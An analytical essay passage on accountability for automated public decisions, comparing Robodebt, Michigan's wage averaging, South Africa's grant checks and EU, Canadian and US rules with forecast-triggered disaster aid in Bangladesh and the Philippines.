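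EU or national lawmakers can waive the second verification for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider the requirement disproportionate. This exception is large because governments have the most use for this technology in those fields. Whether a traveller gets two reviewers will therefore depend largely on the camera's location.

None of the duties for high-risk AI applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agency that buys benefits software today can therefore run it for a year before the law requires a trained overseer.

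Some of the EU AI Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, including limits on live facial recognition by police in public places. Police need advance permission from a court or an independent authority to use it. In an urgent case they can start without permission, but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the application fails, they must stop immediately and delete the data. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the system's output. This is a sensible compromise, because the power to act early expires quickly unless the court or authority approves it.

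The Act also leaves out much of the software that has caused trouble, because it isn't meant to cover programs that only follow rules written by people. Michigan's method of averaging wages, which divided them by 13, would probably not count as AI, regardless of how many people were accused because of it.

### Robodebt and the law Australia has not passed

Australia's welfare department made nearly the same mistake as Michigan. From 2015 to 2019, it divided the annual income in people's tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. The public called the scheme Robodebt.

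Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and then truthfully reports no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Averaging her annual income of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while claiming. Averaging is accurate only for people whose pay barely changes, and they are the least likely to need benefits for part of a year.

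The department had previously used such a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Under Robodebt, it asked the person to explain the difference, often with payslips several years old. If the person did not reply or could not find the payslips, it calculated a debt from the average. This reversed the burden of proof, because the law required the department to have evidence of what someone actually earned in the relevant fortnights. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt, against Deanna Amato, was not valid.

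When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. (Recanati gives 381,000 as the number of people wrongly flagged, but it is the number who paid.) The government refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid another A$112 million.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received internal legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal indicated that it would not. A public service inquiry later found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times.

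The government agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, and a court approved the settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure seems to include about A$1 billion of cancelled debts that the government had never collected. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, so the A$475 million averages roughly A$3,800 each.

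The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider a consistent law on automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. Progress has been slow:

- From November 2024 to January 2025 the government consulted the public. It spoke with 46 stakeholders and received more than 40 submissions, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024).
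- In 2026 it was still developing the framework, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), which confirms that it accepted both recommendations.
- Later that year, the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* again listed developing a framework among its aims.
- On 7 September 2026 an independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced a bill of her own.

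A bill from independent MP Kate Chaney would require a human override for high-risk decisions and a fast right to review (Kate Chaney MP, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, 2026). Agencies would also have to assess the risks before automating, and the Ombudsman could audit them, according to the parliamentary tracking site OPAX (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The site lists no vote on the bill, and bills from independents rarely pass without government support.

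Agencies continue to automate decisions. According to Chaney, an algorithm determined aged-care funding for most of a year, and no human could correct the result. The Ombudsman opened an investigation and the Senate forced a change, but staff can now override the result only when it is "clearly incorrect". In June, the University of Technology Sydney published an objection to a disability insurance bill that would allow automated decisions "with so few safeguards" (UTS 2026).

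From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by Australia's Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of significant decisions they substantially automate and what personal data they use. This may help journalists and lawyers find another scheme like Robodebt, but it does not give people who receive debt notices a new right to stop them.

A general law might not have stopped Robodebt, since it was already illegal. A duty to publish the legal basis before starting would have had a better chance of stopping it, because someone outside the department could then have noticed that the scheme had none. The auditing body could do more here than another list of rights could.

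### Safeguards that depend on the stakes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, imposes a publication duty on the federal government. It covers technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement, whether or not the technology is called AI. It would therefore cover a program that averages wages, and one that only recommends a decision.

Before a department starts using a system, it answers a long questionnaire about the system's effects and publishes the result. The answers put the system on one of four levels, from level one, where the effects are minor and easy to reverse, to level four, where they are very serious and irreversible. Software may make the final decision at the two lower levels, but a person must make it at the two higher ones. A level-three system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level-four system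 needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At every level, people must have a way to challenge the decision.

This approach directs staff time to the decisions where a mistake would do most harm. But it depends heavily on the questionnaire, which the department fills in itself. A department that considered proving eligibility a small burden, as HMRC did, might choose too low a level. The directive is also an internal policy. The Treasury Board can press a department to comply, but there are no fines, and someone harmed by a system generally has to challenge the decision itself in court. The directive does not bind the provinces, which run most welfare programmes, and it exempts national security systems.

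*Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (Santoro, 2026) supports the early checks. Santoro argues that a reviewer at the end of the process sees only results shaped by earlier choices, so governments should set limits on a system's aims, data and powers before they deploy it, and write those limits into the contract with the supplier. Santoro's main example is an imaginary city, but Michigan is a better one, because nobody reviewing a single case there could have changed the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud.

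The US has guidance instead of a general statute. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which tells federal agencies how to handle *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. The rules apply even if a human is involved in the process.

For these systems, agencies must test the software and assess its impact before use, monitor it afterwards, train its operators, and give those affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for instance if it would seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver to the budget office. This makes a named official responsible for each waiver, but that official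 works for the same agency.

The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue. It excludes national security systems and, like the EU's AI Act, software that only follows rules written by people. That second exclusion probably covers ICE's search of a police database for 1.3 million students' names. The memorandum doesn't apply to Michigan's agency because it is a state agency. The people affected in both cases had to rely on older laws about fair procedure.

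### South Africa's grant in court

A South African case tests whether a government can justify quick automated checks by letting people appeal afterwards. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to adults with almost no income. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks applicants' bank accounts every month and refuses anyone who received more than R624.

The software could not reliably tell income from other money. Any deposit could count as income, including a loan or cash held for a relative, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Rules introduced in April 2022 also made applications online-only and gave the check of bank accounts priority if it conflicted with other government databases.

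The High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) records that approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. Wits University attributes the fall to the digital process, but the new rules also cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Many of the people who lost approval may have been over the new limit, so the drop is poor evidence of how often the software was wrong.

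Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice (IEJ) and #PayTheGrants, sued in 2023. South Africa has a data protection rule much like Article 22, but the groups relied mainly on the constitution, which guarantees access to social assistance. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala ruled for them and ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise the grant and the income limit over time. Twala also found the bank and database checks unlawful, according to the IEJ's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026).

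Twala gave the government permission to appeal that March (Damons, 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*). The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, defended speed by saying that a grant awarded month by month needs a "speedy verification process", and that human decisions for the 15 million people on the system would cause "administrative paralysis". People wrongly excluded because of outdated data could appeal and have the data corrected.

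Van Eeden is right about the numbers if somebody has to review every case. At ten minutes each, 15 million checks would take 2.5 million hours a month, or more than 15,000 full-time staff. But SASSA could let the software approve people and send doubtful cases for review, or warn those already receiving the grant before it stops. If the bank check flagged 100,000 recipients in a month, paying them all once more while they explained the deposits would cost R37 million, about 1.2% of that month's grants, even if every flag were correct.

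The argument about appeals is much weaker. The rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal, so an appeal mostly repeated the original check. Someone whose account showed a loan, for example, could not use the appeal to prove that the money was borrowed. The government conceded in the High Court that the procedure was too narrow.

*SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that campaigners told the appeal judges that database errors wrongly excluded 33% of people and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of refusals were wrong and those who appealed were typical, 1,000 appeals would include about 330 from people who should have had the grant, but only ten would succeed. These figures come from one side, and it isn't clear how the campaigners measured the 33%. Even so, a 99% rejection rate should worry the government, given the limits on evidence.

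The Treasury also warned that raising the grant's payment and income limit could cost up to R139 billion a year. That cost is a serious objection to the part of the ruling that directs public spending, but it has little bearing on whether SASSA may treat a loan as a wage.

According to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, the appeal over the grant was still undecided on 25 November. An appeal normally suspends the order under challenge, so applicants have probably gained little from winning in the High Court almost two years ago. The government has extended the grant until March 2028 but is delaying a permanent replacement until the court rules.

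## Disaster aid released by forecast under rules agreed in advance

Most of the agencies described so far acted on flags too readily, but responders can also act too slowly. Forecasters warned of the 2011 famine in Somalia for 11 months, but most donors held back until the UN declared a famine, and by then tens of thousands of people had probably died. Aid agencies have since tried to prevent such delays by agreeing in advance which forecast will release money, how much, and for what. When a flood threatened northern Bangladesh in July 2020, a rule of this kind gave three UN agencies authority, within four hours of the forecast, to spend $5.2 million.

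### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, predicted poor rains for the region in August 2010, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). The rains at the end of the year failed. FEWS NET issued alerts in November, February, March, May and June, and held three meetings with aid agencies in Nairobi, as Third World Resurgence reports. The March warnings mentioned famine, according to FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012).

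FEWS NET and a UN unit that monitors Somalia produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings before the UN declared famine on 20 July 2011. Bailey (2012), in *Famine Early Warning and Early Action*, finds that donors barely increased funding in response to these warnings. Funding had reached $309 million by the day of the declaration and $625 million a month later. A later estimate put the deaths from the famine at 258,000.

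Bailey, who interviewed 30 people from donors, aid agencies and forecasting bodies, thinks officials had good personal reasons to wait. An official who paid for a crisis that never came risked blame for wasting taxpayers' money, and anyone could trace the decision. "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line," one aid worker said. Blame for a famine was shared much more widely, because preventing one would have taken several donors. Officials also got little credit for success, since a famine that aid has prevented looks much like a false alarm.

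The officials had to justify their spending to what Bovens calls a forum, but they had hardly any forum to answer to for delays. Somalis at risk could not question a ministry in London or Washington. One interviewee said aid agencies often had no record showing whether anyone had decided to wait.

Fear of blame was probably not the main cause, though. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) puts more weight on the war. The Islamist group al Shabaab controlled the worst-affected areas and barred many aid agencies. The UN's World Food Programme had already left in January 2010 after attacks on its staff. Under American law, aid workers risked prison if supplies reached al Shabaab. Funding for the region fell by half between 2008 and 2011, and agencies did not ask for more, because they thought donors would refuse.

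### How often an early payment can be wrong

Bailey also uses cost estimates for drought aid to work out how many false alarms donors could afford. In Wajir, a district of Kenya, early action would cost about $85 million and a full emergency response $257 million. Assuming early action makes the emergency response unnecessary, it saves money overall if more than about a third of warnings are right (85 ÷ 257). In southern Ethiopia the figures are $209 million and $1,614 million, so only about one warning in eight has to be right.

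These thresholds are based only on money, so a donor who also values the lives saved should accept more false alarms. A precision of 31%, as in the earlier benefits example, is a poor basis for cutting off someone's income, but a drought warning with the same precision would nearly pay for itself in Wajir. The estimates are rough, and early action may prevent only part of an emergency, but near-certainty is still the wrong standard for deciding when to act.

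### What the parties agree before the flood

*Anticipatory action* is aid that arrives before a forecast disaster, or before its worst effects. It usually relies on a *pre-agreed trigger*, a forecast threshold that releases money for actions already approved. *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020), from OCHA, the UN office that coordinates disaster relief, contains the plan for Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) provided the money.

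| What the plan settled | Bangladesh, June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Readiness threshold | More than a 50% chance, ten days ahead, that the Jamuna River will carry over 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days |
| Activation threshold | A five-day forecast that the river will rise more than 0.85 metres above the government's danger level |
| Who confirms it | A forecasting team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent, which logs the forecasts twice a day |
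| Approved actions | Cash, animal feed, waterproof storage drums, hygiene and health kits |
| Money | $5.34 million for three UN agencies |
| If the second forecast never comes | Agencies return what they have not spent |

A flow of 100,000 cubic metres a second occurs about once every five years. The danger level is roughly the height of the fields, and houses usually stand about a metre higher, so the activation threshold is close to the level at which water enters homes.

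The head of OCHA approved the plan on 26 June. CERF had its approval letters ready to send as soon as the forecasting team confirmed the first threshold. The UN's most senior official in Bangladesh could then call a meeting, but only to coordinate the work. Nobody had to decide again whether the flood justified the money, and nobody could change the projects.

The two thresholds let agencies begin with cheap preparations and commit most of the money later, when the forecast is more reliable. India's procedure for disputed bank payments similarly starts with a quick hold and delays seizure until police have more evidence.

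### Ten days in July 2020

On 4 July, eight days after the plan's approval, the forecast showed the river crossing the readiness threshold. Within four hours, the agencies had authority to spend, which made this CERF's fastest allocation ever, according to OCHA's *UN helps monsoon-affected river communities in Bangladesh before peak flooding hits*. The banks could not transfer the money that quickly, so the agencies had arranged to advance their own funds. Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* attributes the speed to approvals that officials had completed beforehand.

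Over the following week, WFP telephoned households on existing lists of poor families. The government's forecast crossed the activation threshold on 11 July, and WFP sent the first cash on 14 July, three days before the predicted peak at the main gauge. Each household received 4,500 taka (about $53), or roughly two weeks' spending on food. In the 2019 flood, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak.

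The payment system was the weak point. The plan was to give cash to 61,500 households, including 6,000 through the Red Crescent. WFP eventually targeted 40,000, reached 38,000 by telephone and paid 23,434. It had time to contract only one mobile payment company, bKash, and could not pay people whose bKash accounts were inactive or whose details were wrong. The families it could not pay were poor enough to qualify and lived in the same villages as those who were paid.

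CERF (2023) reports that more than 220,000 people received support before the peak, at a cost of $2.8 million. Anticipation Hub's *Bangladesh Rapid Response* gives a final total of 321,715 people, against a plan for 390,000. If the two reports count people in the same way, about a third of the final total got help only after the peak. The $2.8 million may likewise cover only part of the $5.2 million release.

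### What the cash changed

The failed payments gave researchers a comparison group. For *The Importance of Being Early?* (2026), Pople, Hill and colleagues surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded because of their bKash accounts. They phoned the households 10 to 12 weeks after the flood and interviewed a smaller group again at five months. The right-hand column adds the estimated effect of the cash to the result for households without it.

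| Outcome | No cash | With cash |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before the survey | 80% | 84% |
| Household took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Household moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Most of these effects are modest, which is unsurprising for $53 in a flood that lasted more than a month. The reduction in hunger during the flood was larger, but that result is less certain because it relies on what about 1,440 households recalled five months later. The published article puts the reduction at 62%, while an earlier version of the study put it at 36%, according to Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*.

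The researchers did not assign the cash at random. Families with working accounts were slightly better educated, and they may have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as savings. The main results on welfare held among respondents with no schooling, so education is unlikely to explain them.

The study also compares cash with no cash, rather than cash before a flood with cash soon after it. Getting the money a day earlier seemed to improve children's meals and life satisfaction slightly, but neither result held up after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. An article from the Center for Global Development therefore goes too far when it says the study "shows that speed is crucial". The better evidence for paying early is that people did things they could only have done before the flood, such as moving animals. But the payment may have worked partly as a warning, since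 only 60% of the families without cash said they had been warned.

Such evaluations are still rare. Pople and colleagues cite one other recent example, a 2025 study of payments to Mongolian herders before a severe winter.

### Arguing about errors in June instead of July

OCHA's plan included an estimate of how often its triggers would be wrong. In records going back to 1987, the readiness threshold would have been crossed five times, and the river reached the activation level after only two of those. The river also reached the activation level three times without a readiness alert. So the ten-day forecast would have been wrong three times out of five and would have missed three severe floods out of five. (The plan also gives 30% as the share of correct alerts in one place, but its own counts support 40%.)

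That is poor, but a false readiness alert leads only to some telephone calls and the transport of supplies. The five-day forecast, which released most of the spending, was better. At another station on the river, it had predicted 67% of floods above the danger level, and 29% of its alarms were false. If the activation threshold performs similarly, about seven payouts in ten will go to places that flood, and a third of the floods will bring no payout.

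People could debate those numbers in June without delaying anyone's aid. A higher threshold would have wasted less money but missed more floods. By July the officials releasing the money only had to show that the forecast had crossed the threshold. This removes much of the personal risk that Bailey describes, because an official who follows the rule doesn't have to decide personally whether to trust a forecast. Anyone who thinks the payment was a mistake can ask the people who set the threshold to justify it.

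A rule agreed in advance can still be a bad one. Michigan's managers had also decided in advance that a missing reply meant fraud, and their software applied that rule just as reliably. The Bangladesh plan was better because it stated its known errors, ran for only two years and provided for an independent evaluation. CERF also made the plan's rule harder to change at the last minute than the payroll check in HMRC's pilot, which staff moved at a workshop.

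### The Philippine law on imminent disasters

The Bangladesh plan was an agreement among aid agencies, whereas the Philippines has given its own officials legal authority to act on a forecast. The president signed the law, the Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12287* (2025), on 12 September 2025. UN Philippines' *Philippines Humanitarian Country Team Welcomes Republic Act No. 12287* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the world. The national disaster council asked for such a policy in 2022, and the country's civil defence office then drafted the law with help from WFP.

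The president may declare a *state of imminent disaster* on the recommendation of the national disaster council. Governors and mayors may do so for their own areas on the recommendation of a regional council. The council must first assess the risk and find that the likely impact is severe. There must also be three days to act before the hazard arrives, and the government can extend this period to five.

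A declaration lets officials use national and local disaster funds to buy and distribute food, help the poorest residents, position rescue teams and order evacuations. Spending from local disaster funds must be proportionate to the forecast severity, the time available and the expected damage, on a scale that the implementing rules must set. The civil defence office must collect figures on the money spent and the estimated losses avoided, and a committee of ten members of Congress oversees the law.

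If the storm turns away, the law also requires the council to recommend lifting the declaration. Unspent money goes back to the treasury or a local trust fund, welfare offices store the food, and contractors receive fair payment for work they have done. An official who made an honest declaration on a bad forecast therefore has a lawful way to end it, which should make the decision to declare less frightening.

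Anyone who manipulates an assessment to support an improper declaration faces 6 to 12 years in prison, a fine, or both, and public officials can be barred from office for life. This is a reasonable precaution because a declaration allows disaster funds to be spent. But the law creates no matching offence for manipulating an assessment to avoid a declaration. Officials who suppress a warning could still be punished in some cases, because maliciously spreading false information is a crime and the country's 2010 disaster act punishes neglect of duty that leads to deaths. However, the new penalty is mainly for acting wrongly, the mistake donor officials feared most before the Somali famine.

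The other important difference from Bangladesh is the word "may", which allows the president to wait even after a council recommends a declaration. This discretion is useful when people on the ground can see something the forecast missed. But a mayor could also use it to get money before an election, or a president to avoid alarming tourists. It is unclear how much officials have used the power so far. The three-day requirement, read literally, could also exclude a storm that strengthens suddenly two days from land.

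### Who gets nothing

A threshold always leaves out people whose flood falls just short of it. The Jamuna did not reach the trigger level in 2021 or 2022, so CERF paid nothing under the plan in either year, according to Anticipation Hub's *How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*. A family flooded by heavy local rain, or by a river below the trigger level, had to wait for ordinary relief. The second activation in Bangladesh, apparently the latest there, came in July 2024, when CERF released $6.2 million to four agencies, according to Daily Sun's *UN disburses $6.2M to support vulnerable flood-hit families in Bangladesh* (2024).

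The plan also covered only five districts. The 2020 floods had affected more than 5.5 million people by early August, and the programme reached 321,715 of them, or about 6%. Even within the five districts, WFP relied on old lists because Covid restrictions prevented it from registering new families. The Red Crescent planned to find people missing from those lists and pay them through post offices, but it needed the ten-day warning to do this. If only the five-day forecast predicted a flood, the people hardest to find would therefore be the most likely to miss out.

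Someone will always want to make an exception. If the forecast is a few centimetres below the threshold, local staff who can see the water rising have a strong case for paying anyway. CERF guaranteed one payout in two years and left any other to a case-by-case decision. This keeps some flexibility, but with a second flood, officials would again have to justify an uncertain payment. If exceptions become common, agencies will learn to lobby for them, and the threshold will no longer protect anyone from blame.

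Pressure can also come from donors who do not want to pay. Seal and Bailey proposed automatic triggers partly to keep foreign policy out of the decision, but acknowledged that donor governments would resist giving up control over it. A trigger could have released money for Somalia in March 2011, but al Shabaab could still have kept aid workers out, and American prosecutors could still have charged those workers. CERF paid ahead of forecast hunger in Somalia in 2020, according to its results report for that year. By November 2024, CERF (2024) listed the Somali arrangement as no longer active.

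Hunger is also harder to measure with one number than a river's level is. Chatham House's *How to bolster food security through global early-warning systems* (2025) argues that warning systems have to cover several hazards at once, because one can set off another. A drought trigger that measures only rainfall could miss a famine caused by moderately poor rains, high food prices and a blockade together.

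### Why a wrong payment is easier to accept

If the Jamuna had stayed within its banks in July 2020, WFP would have sent about $1.2 million in cash to 23,434 poor families who did not need it for a flood. Among the families who received the money, 91% spent some of it on food or water, and they would presumably have done much the same without a flood. The transfer had no conditions, so nobody would have asked for the money back. A family that receives $53 by mistake also has little need for prior notice or a hearing.

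Donors share the cost of a payment triggered by a wrong forecast, and they chose the threshold and can afford the error, whereas the loss from a wrongly stopped benefit falls mostly on one person. Donors can therefore act on a much less reliable forecast than would justify stopping a benefit, as long as they are only making a payment.

A false alarm still uses up part of CERF's limited budget, and $5 million spent on a flood that does not come is unavailable for a real one. Repeated false alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning.

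The argument does not cover everything a government might do on a forecast. A Philippine declaration can release food and also allow forced evacuation. If police move a farmer and the typhoon misses, the farmer loses several days' work and perhaps the animals left behind. The same forecast might therefore be good enough to justify handing out rice but not ordering people out of their homes.
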